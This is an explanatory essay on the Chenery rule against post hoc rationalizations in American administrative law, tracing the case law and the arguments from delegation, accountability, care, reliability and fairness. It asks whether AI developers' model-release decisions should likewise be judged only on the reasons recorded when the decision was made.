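# Should AI deployment decisions be judged only on reasons stated at the time?

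## The rule against later reasons, and what an AI release decision is

American courts judge a federal agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. If those reasons fail, the agency's lawyers cannot save the decision in court with better ones. Lawyers call such a late defence a post hoc rationalization, meaning a reason given for a decision that was not made for that reason. The rule against it comes from the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), so lawyers call it the Chenery rule. A plainer name is the contemporaneous-reasons rule. It binds public agencies but not the private companies that develop AI models, and whether regulators and company boards should hold those companies to a similar rule is debatable.

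Suppose a company releases a model and gives as its reason that, in tests, the model was no real help to a novice trying to break into a computer network. Four months later, a novice uses the model to break into one. The company now defends the release by arguing instead that equally capable models were already free to download, so withholding this one would have prevented nothing. The new argument may be true, and may even be better than the original, but nobody at the company made or checked it when deciding whether to release the model. Should a regulator, or the company's own board, consider it when judging the release?

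### The two Chenery decisions

The Chenery litigation grew out of a corporate reorganization. Federal Water Service Corporation was a holding company that owned securities of water, gas and electric companies. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 gave the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power to approve or reject such companies' reorganizations. Federal's managers filed a plan in November 1937 and two more after it. All three gave a share of the new company to the class of stock through which the managers controlled Federal, and the SEC would not accept them. A fourth plan, in March 1940, cancelled that class and gave nearly all of the new company to Federal's preferred stockholders.

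While the plans were before the SEC, the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares through brokers on the open market. Under the fourth plan, they would have received more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock for those shares. They had paid $328,346.89 for holdings that would have a book value (the value in the company's accounts) of $1,162,431.90 after the reorganization. They freely admitted buying the shares to protect their interests in the company.

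The SEC found no fraud or concealment and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it still objected. It reasoned that managers of a company in reorganization are fiduciaries, who must put the interests of others before their own, and that courts had long restricted trustees who dealt in property they held for someone else. The SEC said it was merely applying these principles from court decisions. In September 1941 it approved the plan on the condition that the managers surrender their new shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, while all other preferred stockholders received stock in the new company.

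This misstated the law. Courts had never forbidden managers to buy their company's stock simply because they were managers, and the SEC had conceded this by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. Its lawyers now argued that managers control the timing of a reorganization they start and hold statutory powers that no other representative of the security holders has. They said the SEC knew from long experience what this could lead to, and that this justified the strict treatment of the managers.

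Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, agreed that the Act allowed the SEC to weigh such things. But the SEC had not weighed them in 1941, and he wrote that its order had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the job of deciding what was fair to investors. If the justices upheld the order on a judgment the SEC had never made, they would be making that judgment themselves. Frankfurter compared this to an appeal that depends on a fact only a jury may find. If the jury has not found that fact, the appeal judges cannot find it themselves. He added that a court cannot review a decision without knowing the considerations behind it.

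The Court sent the case back to the SEC (a remand). The reorganized company then asked the SEC to treat the managers' shares like everyone else's, and in February 1945 the SEC refused. This time it based its refusal on the managers' conflict of interest instead of the old trust cases. A holding company's managers set accounting and dividend policies down to the operating companies, so they can affect the price of its stock. In a voluntary reorganization they also draft the plan, can amend it at any time, and have chances to learn early how the SEC is likely to rule. If they are buying stock at the same time, they have a motive to use their position so that the public sells cheaply. The SEC did not accuse these managers of doing so or find that they had bad intent. It refused them the profit because it thought it would be practically impossible to prove that such cases involved no unfairness.

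The D.C. Circuit struck this order down too, in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1946), because it thought the 1943 ruling barred the SEC from issuing it. The Supreme Court disagreed in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), holding that the earlier ruling had rejected a reason and had not decided what should happen to the shares. On remand the SEC had to consider the problem afresh, and it could reach the same result on proper grounds. The 1947 opinion also contains the usual formulation of the rule: a court must judge an agency's discretionary decision "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency", and the agency must state those grounds clearly enough that nobody has to guess at them.

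The managers won in 1943 but still lost their profit. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting that year, had predicted that the SEC would simply change the form of its decision. Justice Robert Jackson complained in 1947 that the Court was upholding the identical order, on the same evidence and under the same statute. Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent, wrote the 1947 opinion, and Frankfurter now dissented. Jackson was right that the order had not changed. The SEC's lawyers had offered the Court a *new reason* for the 1941 order, meaning one first given after the decision to defend it, and the Court refused it. In 1945 the SEC itself made a *new decision*, which required it to work out the reasoning and take responsibility for it. A new decision counts only from its own date and does not repair the old one. The 1945 order nonetheless took away gains from purchases made years earlier,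 and the Court accepted this because it thought that letting managers keep such gains might do more harm than applying a standard retroactively.

### Decisions that can stand on reasons nobody gave

Appeals courts are more lenient with trial courts than with agencies. If a trial court reaches the right result for a wrong reason, the appeals court must affirm it, as the Supreme Court repeated in a 1940 tax case. Frankfurter left this practice in place in 1943, writing that it would be wasteful to send a case back so that a lower court could reinstate the same decision on a ground the appeals court had the power to supply. His argument works only where the reviewing court has the authority to supply the missing ground, and the court had no such authority over the SEC's policy judgments.

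Courts are most lenient with legislatures. *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) concerned a federal law that required cable television systems to obtain a local franchise but exempted those that served only commonly owned buildings and did not use public rights-of-way. Operators whose small satellite systems linked separately owned buildings called the distinction irrational. An appeals court asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency in charge, what could justify it, and the FCC replied that it knew of nothing beyond what one of the court's own judges had suggested. The Supreme Court still upheld the law and thought of justifications itself. One was that a single landlord can bargain on behalf of all the tenants. Another was that, on a block with many owners, the first operator to install a dish could connect neighbouring buildings with a few feet of cable and undercut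 any rival. The Court called it "constitutionally irrelevant" whether Congress had either reason in mind, because a legislature need not state its reasons for a statute. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but objected that review on these terms was "tantamount to no review at all".

A developer that defends a past release with whatever argument now looks strongest is asking to be judged as Congress was in *Beach*, where any conceivable rational basis was enough to uphold the law. The contemporaneous-reasons rule would instead judge the developer only on the reasons it gave at the time, as the Supreme Court judged the SEC in 1943.

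### Judicial review and the "arbitrary and capricious" test

In judicial review of an agency, a court examines whether the agency acted lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), courts check whether the agency stayed within the powers Congress gave it, whether its decision was reasonable and adequately explained, and whether it followed the required procedures. The contemporaneous-reasons rule applies mainly to the check on explanation. For a court to review an agency's action, someone with a sufficient stake has to sue, and the action generally has to be final.

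The general statute for these lawsuits is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which Congress passed after the New Deal had greatly enlarged the federal government. It sets default procedures for making regulations and deciding individual cases, and it directs courts to overturn agency actions that break the law, abuse the agency's discretion or are "arbitrary" or "capricious". A successful plaintiff gets the decision overturned, not money damages. The Ninth Circuit's *Review of Agency Decisions* (2022), a guide from the federal appeals court for the western states, summarizes what agencies owe in the Supreme Court's phrase "reasoned decisionmaking". Judges created the rule against later reasons in the first Chenery ruling, a Holding Company Act case decided three years before the APA, and later applied it to APA cases.

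The practical meaning of "arbitrary and capricious" comes largely from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). An agency fails the test if it relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view. It must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The test is meant to be narrow. A judge may not strike down a decision for being unwise, and will uphold a poorly written one if the agency's path "may reasonably be discerned". Bolinder (2026) argues that courts applying the test must be highly deferential. In *State Farm*, the Department of Transportation sought an even weaker test, the bare rationality that courts require of a statute,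 but the justices declined to give an agency the same deference as Congress.

The facts show how the test and the rule against later reasons fit together. In 1977 the department ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints, either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which need no action by the passenger. It expected airbags in about 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 the manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99 per cent, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave detached. The department's road safety agency concluded that a requirement costing about $1 billion might now improve safety very little, and withdrew it.

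All nine justices faulted the agency for failing to consider requiring airbags. That was the obvious remedy if detachable belts were the problem, and the agency itself still regarded airbags as effective, but its published explanation did not discuss the option. In court, lawyers defending the withdrawal offered reasons that included the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. The Supreme Court would not consider them, because courts "may not accept appellate counsel's post hoc rationalizations for agency action". The justices split five to four on whether the agency had also dismissed the belts too quickly. The SEC had repeated its decision after remand, but the department adopted a new passive restraint requirement, with a four-year phase-in from September 1986, according to a later Justice Department brief.

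### How a developer releases a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A release decision is the developer's choice to make such a model available to the public, to selected customers or only to the company's own staff. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers make these decisions and compares the practice with risk management in older industries.

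The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators, first tests what the model can do in areas where it could cause serious harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It then compares the results with its safety framework, a published document that sets out which risks it tests for and what safeguards each level of risk requires. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a required response. Some developers' frameworks rule out releasing a model that crosses a threshold, while others require stricter safeguards at each higher threshold. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It should repeat this until the risk is acceptable, or else hold the model back.

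Ziosi and colleagues found gaps in this that make a developer's reasons hard to reconstruct. Developers apply thresholds in different ways, often without the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for, so outsiders have trouble understanding why a given result led to a given decision. Frameworks also tend to cover risks one at a time, and often omit or leave implicit how the developer combines them into a judgment on the whole model. A developer could therefore report that its model was under every threshold without explaining why it thought the release acceptable overall. That explanation is roughly the link between facts and choice that *State Farm* requires of an agency.

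Somebody in the company then has to approve the release. Risk management standards call for staff to record the assessment and for people at the appropriate level to review it. Some developers also prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues find that few developers have done this so far, and for particular risks. A safety case is the closest equivalent to an agency's statement of reasons, because it commits the developer to an argument that others can check. However, it cannot rule out dangers nobody thought of, and it may give false comfort about them.

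Around the time of release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The *decision record* is the larger body of evidence and reasons that the people who approved the release had at the time, and parts of it may never be shared outside the company. A card can also describe a test in detail without disclosing how much the test influenced the decision.

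A release can involve several decisions. Developers often use their most advanced models internally first. Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases, and some researchers suspect that formal governance of internal use decisions is largely absent. The developer may then release the model to selected users, and later to the public. Afterwards it may change the safeguards, revise the system card, restrict access or withdraw the model. Each change in who can use the model, or on what terms, is a decision with its own date, and the reasons for one decision do not automatically apply to the next. A revised system card needs particular care because it may contain an *elaboration* (a fuller account of a reason the developer had already given), a new reason for the original release, or the reasons for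 a new decision to keep the model available.

### Three questions about the same release

In the earlier example, a company's tests showed that its model gave no real help to a novice intruder. People who ask whether the release was "justified" can be asking different questions, and later evidence bears differently on each.

They may be asking whether the stated reasons were adequate, which is the only question the contemporaneous-reasons rule governs. The answer depends on whether the decision record shows that the testers gave the model the tools a novice would have, that the results supported the company's conclusion, and that the company did not overlook an obvious route to harm. The argument that similar models were free to download is irrelevant here because the company did not rely on it. A reviewer can set that argument aside without deciding whether it is sound, just as Frankfurter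 set aside the SEC's new argument without calling it wrong.

Whether the model was in fact safe is a separate question from whether the company reasoned well, and any evidence can help answer it, including evidence found after the release. Competent testers can miss a danger that appears only after users connect the model to new software, and a company that hardly tested may release a safe model by luck. The break-in is strong evidence that the model could do harm, but it does not by itself show that the company reasoned badly, just as a year without incidents would not have shown that it reasoned well.

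A decision about whether to keep the model available now should take full account of the company's later argument. If equally capable models are free to download, withdrawing this one may achieve little. If its safeguards have improved since the break-in, that also supports keeping it available. The company could base a new decision on these reasons, as the SEC based its 1945 order on an account of managers' conflicts that it had not given in 1941. The original release would still have to be judged on the tests. And if the evidence now favours withdrawal, the company's good reasons on release day do not justify keeping the model available.

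## The arguments for the rule and the objections to each

Under the contemporaneous-reasons rule, a court may have to reject a decision that it could easily defend on grounds the agency never mentioned. Defenders of the rule think this drawback is worth accepting, and their arguments concern delegation, political accountability, care, reliability and fairness. These arguments do not all support the same rule. The delegation argument is mainly an objection to judges and lawyers supplying reasons on an agency's behalf, while the reliability argument applies even when an agency head adopts a better reason a year later and sincerely believes it.

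### Delegation

In 1943 the Supreme Court based the rule on delegation. Congress had given the judgment to the SEC, so neither the justices nor the SEC's own lawyers could make it. Frankfurter wrote that this held for "affirming no less than reversing" an agency's orders. A court that upholds an order for its own reasons takes over the agency's job just as much as a court that strikes one down because it would have chosen differently.

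This can happen without anyone intending it. *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (Federalist Society, 1999) reports an example from Judge Silberman of the D.C. Circuit. A judge asks the government's lawyer, in a friendly way, whether the agency means to argue a particular point. The lawyer wants to win and says yes, so the judge's own idea becomes the agency's position.

Black, dissenting in 1943, thought the SEC had already made the necessary judgment. In his view, it had found the plan detrimental to investors, and its members had drawn on their experience of the trade even though they cited court decisions in support. Sending the case back for a fuller explanation would add nothing. He warned that routinely demanding detailed findings would sink agencies in a "quagmire of minutiae" and let judges who disliked a policy attack it through its wording. Frankfurter answered that the Court was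 not asking for "artistic refinement", only for an order that could stand on the grounds the SEC had used. His argument was stronger on the facts, because the SEC had expressly said that it was following the courts. But Black's warning applies wherever an agency's reason is clear and a court only wants a longer explanation.

Other critics accept the delegation argument but say that courts have applied it too broadly. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, studied the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which reviews benefit decisions by the government's Board of Veterans' Appeals. Whether one veteran's back injury began in service is a fact that matters only to that case, and courts can generally overturn such a finding if it is clearly wrong, so the agency does not have exclusive authority over it. Ridgway and Ames would have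 the court decide whether the finding was clearly wrong, and keep the Chenery rule for policy and the general facts behind it. Frankfurter's comparison with juries partly answers them, since it covers cases in which the Board made no finding, but not those in which the finding is plain and only the discussion is inadequate.

Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, traced the rule to the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional principle that limits how far Congress may hand its lawmaking power to others. He rejected two other explanations. The APA cannot be the source, he argued, because it came later and does not mention the rule. Nor does judicial review inherently require the rule, since courts routinely supply reasons for Congress and for lower courts. Under the nondelegation doctrine, courts now ask only whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle"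 to follow. Stack argued that the doctrine once also required the statute to make the agency state its grounds for using the power. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), for example, the Supreme Court objected that Congress had set the President no standard for banning certain oil shipments, and also that his order contained no finding or statement of grounds. On Stack's account, courts still enforce this requirement through the Chenery rule by reading it into every statute that grants such power, so Congress may not let an agency make binding rules without justifying them.

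The Supreme Court's later decision in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) poses a problem for this theory. The Court held that an agency cannot rescue an excessively broad grant of power by adopting its own limits. If nothing the agency says can save the grant, its reasons seem to serve no constitutional purpose. One answer, on Stack's theory, is that Congress imposes the condition through the statute and the agency merely complies. The weakness of this answer is that Congress often did not write the condition down. In *Chenery Unmasked* (2012), the law professor Richard Murphy rejects the constitutional account altogether. He argues that judges invented the rule to encourage agencies to act responsibly and to save courts' time, and that they are free to change it.

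Without Stack's addition, the delegation argument establishes who must give the reason but not when. Suppose the commissioners read their lawyer's brief, agree with it and vote to adopt it. The body that Congress chose has now made the judgment. In 1947 the Court treated this as a new decision, but delegation alone does not explain why the new reason should not count for the old decision, so a deadline requires a separate argument.

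### Questions of law after *Loper Bright*

The delegation argument also implies an exception for questions that Congress did not leave to the agency, because a court takes nothing from the agency by answering them. The clearest example is the meaning of a statute. If a statute allows only one result and the agency reached it for the wrong reason, sending the decision back achieves nothing.

For forty years a separate doctrine kept this exception small. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. Choosing among reasonable readings was therefore partly a policy judgment, and the agency had to give its reasons. Stack called compliance with the Chenery rule "the coin with which the agency pays" for this deference. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court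 overruled *Chevron*, so courts now decide a statute's single best meaning for themselves. If they no longer defer to the agency's reading, it is unclear why they should care which argument the agency used to support it.

The D.C. Circuit took up the problem in July 2026, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The Clean Air Act requires a permit for changes that increase emissions from a large pollution source. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first asks whether a project causes a significant increase, and if so, whether reductions elsewhere at the site offset it. The EPA used to count only a project's increases at the first step. Under a rule it adopted in 2020, it also counts the project's reductions. Suppose the threshold is 40 tons, and a project adds 60 tons of a pollutant in one part of the plant and removes 25 in another. Under the old method,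 the project would have gone on to the second step. Under the new rule, the net increase is 35 tons, so the company needs no permit.

Environmental groups argued that the EPA had adopted its regulation as a policy choice under *Chevron*, so the agency could not now defend it as the best reading of the Act. The D.C. Circuit replied that it was "far from certain" that the Chenery rule applied, and that there was reason to think the rule no longer covers pure questions of statutory meaning. The court did not have to decide, because in 2020 the EPA had also called its reading the best one, and the judges thought it clear that the agency would have adopted the regulation on that ground alone. The EPA believed the change was both lawful and good policy, and *Chevron*'s future was already in doubt in 2018, when the agency revived the approach it had shelved in 2009.

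Trial judges have taken slightly different approaches. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, quotes two of them in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026). In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. MoneyLion Technologies*, the judge held that after *Loper Bright* the Chenery rule does not limit the interpretive arguments a court may consider. In *Matson Navigation v. Department of Transportation*, Judge Randolph Moss pointed out that only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, but he still thought a trial judge must ask whether the agency has anything left to do on remand once the court has settled what the statute means.

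The exception does not cover many decisions, because many statutes give an agency real discretion, and a ruling that the law *permits* a choice does not explain why the agency made it. The EPA case also raised a question of this sort. The environmental groups complained that companies could bundle unrelated changes into one "project", and that the EPA had refused to issue a binding test to prevent it. The court examined the EPA's own explanation, which was that its existing regulations and guidance were enough, that past permits had not shown the problem, and that permitting authorities needed flexibility. The judges accepted this as reasonable without supplying a justification of their own.

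### Political accountability

Voters, legislators and journalists can hold officials responsible for a decision only if they know who made it and why. Officials sometimes prefer to keep this from them, and if an agency can give an uncontroversial reason when it acts and a controversial one when sued, the public learns the controversial reason too late to do much about it. Courts should therefore hold the agency to the reasons it first gave. Ronald Levin, a law professor on the 1998 panel, gave a version of this argument. According to the Federalist Society's summary, he said agency heads answer politically for a decision only if they are ultimately responsible for the discretion behind it, and that the rule helps people know who made a regulation and why.

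The fullest account is by Eidelson (2021), in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*. On the traditional view, he writes, courts check agencies for blunders and illegality, while voters and Congress separately deal with the politics. He finds a different approach in two recent opinions by Chief Justice John Roberts. Under this approach, judges leave the policy alone but make the administration explain itself in a way that exposes it to the political consequences. His main example is *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), in which the Court refused to consider the government's later policy reasons for ending a programme that protected immigrants brought to the country as children. The government had first said that the programme was illegal. Officials who say the law left them no choice can escape much of the blame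 they would face if they said they had chosen to end the programme. The Court worried that the public would lose its chance to respond "fully and in a timely manner". Eidelson was a lawyer for some of the challengers in that case.

One can object that a later reason is public too. If the head of the agency signs it, voters can blame her for it, and they may notice it more in a famous lawsuit than in an official notice. Eidelson's reply has to rest on timing. By the time a lawsuit brings out the new reason, the decision may already be in force, the public may have stopped paying attention, and an election may have passed. If the administration has to start again, it must do the unpopular thing openly, while people can still object. Eidelson considers several doubts about whether this works and about the burden on agencies, and concedes that some are serious.

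The argument is strongest for decisions that many people notice. Few voters will learn how the EPA adds up emissions at the first step of a permit test, though the affected industries and the relevant congressional committees will. Eidelson also limits his argument to executive-branch agencies and sets aside independent agencies such as the SEC, so it does not directly support the rule in the SEC dispute that produced it.

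Eidelson's account might even require a stricter rule than the present one, because he suggests that courts concerned with accountability might discount an agency's fallback reasons. An agency that says "the law requires this, and in any case it is good policy" lets each audience hear the reason it prefers, and nobody can be sure which one the officials would have defended alone. The D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's emissions rule on one of two such grounds, asking whether the agency would have acted on that ground by itself. That is a sensible test of causation, but the public still can't tell which reason to hold the agency to.

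### Care

The argument from care is that people think harder about a decision when they know they will have to explain it, and that writing the reasons down exposes gaps. They will take less care if they expect to repair the explanation later. Decisions should therefore be better if the court refuses to hear later reasons. Silberman said on the 1998 panel that the rule encourages agencies to examine a policy closely before anyone sues.

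Psychologists have tested part of this. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the experiments on people who had to justify their judgments and concluded that accountability makes people more thorough and self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves. They must not know their audience's views, but they must expect it to be well informed, to have a legitimate reason for asking, to care about accuracy, and to be more interested in how they reasoned than in the result.

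In experiments, the effect of asking people to justify their views depended heavily on when they learned they would have to. Tetlock (1983), in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, gave people evidence from a murder case in varying order. People who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. So did people who learned only after reading that they would have to justify it, because by then it was too late to change how they took in the evidence. People who learned this before reading did not make the mistake. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked people for their views on controversial political issues. People who had not yet committed themselves, and who expected to justify their views to someone whose own views they didn't know, thought in more complex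 ways and considered objections. Once people had committed themselves, having to justify their views led them to collect arguments for what they had already said.

These results favour asking for reasons early, but agencies only partly meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Officials usually do not know which judges will hear a case, and judges applying the *State Farm* test look at reasoning more than results. But most judges are generalists, and an agency that has published a proposed regulation already has a position to defend when it writes the final explanation. Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability can make judgment worse. People who must justify themselves sometimes choose whatever is easiest to defend, or give weight to irrelevant information because they are afraid to omit it.

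Lawyers make a similar complaint about agencies. Shapiro and Murphy (2016), in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, argue that agencies spend too much effort on impenetrable explanations that try to answer any question a possibly hostile judge might ask years later. Companies that oppose a regulation have an incentive to submit a large number of comments, since each one may raise a point the agency fails to answer. Yet the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a regulation's basis and purpose.

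Patricia Wald, a longtime judge on the D.C. Circuit, reported in *Thirty Years of Administrative Law in the D.C. Circuit* that the EPA's explanation of all its national air quality standards took up one page in 1971. In 1987 its review of just one of those standards filled 36 pages, supported by 100 staff papers. These page counts do not show whether the decisions improved. Wald also doubted that critics had strong evidence for their broader claim that courts were paralysing agencies.

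The veterans' court sends almost 80 per cent of its cases back to the Board, and about four-fifths of those remands are for inadequate reasons. If the demand for reasons made the Board more careful, one might expect its decisions to change. Ridgway and Ames found that the share of claims the Board granted did not change over decades. In individual cases, the court's complaints about reasoning had little connection to a different final result, although the cases took much longer.

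This weakens the argument from care but does not refute it. The Board may have made better choices about *which* veterans receive benefits even though its grant rate stayed constant. The court's judges also varied widely in what they sent back, so the Board may have had no consistent standard to learn from. And on remand, the Board must give better reasons after it has already reached a result, when the psychological experiments suggest it would defend the same result more strongly. It is harder to explain why the grant rate did not change even though the Board knew before every decision that the court might review it.

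Wald reported that the D.C. Circuit reversed or remanded agency decisions at a fairly steady rate of about 22 per cent, and that inadequate explanation, more than lack of evidence, accounted for most of its reversals. She could not understand why agencies did not test their written explanations on critical readers, as lawyers rehearse their arguments before a hearing. If the fear of losing in court worked as well as the argument assumes, agencies would routinely take such an easy precaution.

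### Reliability

Levin told the 1998 panel that once a policy is in place, the agency has a stake in it and an incentive to offer any rationale that will preserve it. Someone defending a policy can often find a plausible reason for it, whether or not anyone considered that reason at the time, and judges cannot easily tell which reasons mattered. So a reason first given after the policy is in place is poor evidence of how the agency decided, and courts should not rely on it.

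People can invent reasons for a choice afterwards even when they have nothing to gain. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Each participant judged 15 pairs. On some trials the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three of these the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately in about 13 per cent of these three trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The rest explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen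 wore none. Independent raters found these explanations about as specific, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices.

Opinions on public questions can be just as easy to change. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current political issues. After each participant answered, a hidden slip of paper reversed the meaning of two statements, and the experimenter asked the participant to explain their answers. About 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view. A little over half argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of what they had first said.

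An agency has files, drafts and many employees, so it is harder to fool than a participant in the experiments, and nobody secretly reverses its regulations. The experiments do support the narrower point that sincerity and fluency are poor signs that a reason was the real one, which strengthens the case for looking at what people wrote down at the time. They also raise a difficulty for the rule. Participants gave their false explanations seconds after choosing, and an agency's official explanation often comes after the real choice too, when its leaders have settled on a policy and the staff are drafting the justification. A dated document can therefore show that a reason was given on time without showing that it influenced the decision.

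Reviewers can be biased by knowing how a decision turned out. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students judged decisions other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that carried a known risk of death. On a scale from −3 to +3, students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the patient survived and −0.05 if he died. They understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but the ratings were still higher when the outcome was good.

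The Chenery rule does not remove this bias. A judge who ignores every later argument may still know how the decision turned out, as the students did, and may read the original reasons more harshly after a disaster. The rule stops the defender from looking for a justification that fits the outcome, but it leaves a person who made a sound decision and had bad luck exposed to hindsight.

A more basic objection is that a person's motive for making an argument doesn't show whether the argument is sound. A lawyer desperate to win may still be right, and a judge can check the argument against the evidence. This is a good objection where the judge can check everything. But judges reviewing policy give weight to the agency's judgment because they cannot fully check it. A court cannot work out from the record, for example, how many lives a safety rule must save to be worth a billion dollars. If the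 court is going to trust someone's judgment on such a question, it matters whether that person was trying to get the answer right or to defend an answer already given. The argument from reliability is therefore strongest for discretionary judgments and weak for calculations that anyone can repeat.

### Fairness

People who challenge an agency's decision rely on the reasons the agency gave when they choose their arguments, hire experts and decide whether a lawsuit is worth the money. If the agency can change its reasons in court, the challengers may find that they have refuted reasons that no longer matter, and that it is too late to give the agency evidence against the new ones. That would be unfair, so the agency should have to defend the reasons it originally gave.

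In *Remand Without Reversal*, Wu and Williams (2000) make a constitutional version of this argument. They criticize the D.C. Circuit for returning badly explained decisions to agencies while leaving them in force, and argue that due process requires courts to evaluate an agency's choice on the record the agency made. This version is persuasive when a person's licence or benefits are at stake, but weaker for general regulations, because the Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that the Constitution does not entitle each person to a hearing on a measure that affects a great many people alike.

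Christopher Wright, then the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, complained on the 1998 panel that the rule might unfairly favour challengers, because their arguments change when they sue. A company often uses one team of lawyers to comment on a proposed regulation and another for the lawsuit. The new lawyers write clearer briefs and raise points nobody put to the agency. When the agency's lawyer answers a new point, the answer looks like a post hoc rationalization, even if it only applies the agency's old reason to a new objection. A court can meet much of this objection by refusing to hear points that challengers could have raised earlier, and by letting the agency answer those it does hear. Levin, who defended the rule, was also willing to let lawyers argue that a poorly expressed reason had been part of the agency's thinking all along.

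Even then, fairness does not obviously require courts to exclude late reasons. A court could accept the new reason, give the challengers time and a chance to submit evidence, and make the agency pay for the wasted work. That would be fair to the challengers, though the agency's policy would then first be worked out in court. Fairness and delegation together make exclusion attractive, because the agency is the proper place to hear new evidence on policy.

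### Friendly, Wald and Murphy on a more flexible rule

Some of the rule's critics are judges who applied it. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge in New York, concluded in *Chenery Revisited* (1969) that courts were applying three separate principles of review under one name. He treated them as tools of judicial discretion. He wrote that he had hoped to find a sure guide to every case, but "the grail has eluded me". He had come to doubt that such a guide existed, and thought applying the rule might depend more on judgment than on a fixed method.

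Wald was committed to reasoned decision-making, but she wrote in 1997 that if she were to relax any part of it, it would be the ban on new explanations from government lawyers. Murphy quotes her at the head of *Chenery Unmasked*. She had in mind cases in which the lawyer's explanation is a good one and "everyone knows that the agency would be happy to accept it", so a remand seems to add only delay. Defenders can reply that the agency's willingness to accept the explanation proves little, because the agency wants to win and will naturally accept whatever the judges find convincing.

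Murphy objects to the categorical form of the rule because he thinks relying on a later reason is sometimes sensible. Judges recognize this, so they avoid the rule when it produces a silly result, sometimes without admitting it. Murphy calls this cheating and blames it for making the law more confused than it needs to be. The text of the APA gives him some support, because it requires courts to consider whether an error was prejudicial, meaning whether it made a difference. A rule that sends a decision back regardless of what the agency would have done is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The Supreme Court acknowledged the "tension" in 2025, as the D.C. Circuit noted in the EPA case.

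He would replace the categorical rule with a *rule of reason*, under which judges decide pragmatically whether to accept a later explanation. He thinks the existing rule serves agency responsibility and judicial efficiency, so a court would presumably consider whether refusing the explanation serves those ends in the case before it. That test would weigh against a lawyer's new theory about a disputed question of policy and in favor of a new explanation of a minor point that could not have changed the result.

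Murphy and Sidney Shapiro later made a more definite proposal, which would let an agency defend a regulation with a later reason if the information behind that reason had been open to public scrutiny while the agency was making the regulation. In *State Farm*, the government's lawyers argued that airbags were hard to fit in small cars. Under this proposal, the justices could have considered that argument if the evidence about small cars had been available for public comment.

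Shapiro and Murphy point out that their proposal is less radical than it sounds. When Congress passed the APA, courts reviewed regulations much as they still review statutes. In *Pacific States Box & Basket Co. v. White* (1935), the Supreme Court had asked only whether one could reasonably conceive of facts that would support the regulation, and lower courts used that approach into the 1960s. Judges did not extend the contemporaneous-reasons rule to ordinary regulations until the 1970s. But the older practice is an unattractive precedent because it demanded little more than "a lawyer with enough creativity", as the legal scholar Richard Pierce observed in a passage Shapiro and Murphy quote. Their proposal is stricter because it requires real, public evidence.

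The proposal would answer most of the fairness argument, since challengers would already have seen the evidence, but it would do less to answer the others. Officials who never considered small cars would still have made no judgment about them, and the public would have seen the data without learning that the agency meant to rely on it. The lawyers would still be choosing the facts that helped them most from a large file. Shapiro and Murphy accept some of these losses because they also value an agency's effectiveness. They think a rule that protects workers or the environment should not fail because of a defect in the explanation that the agency could easily have fixed.

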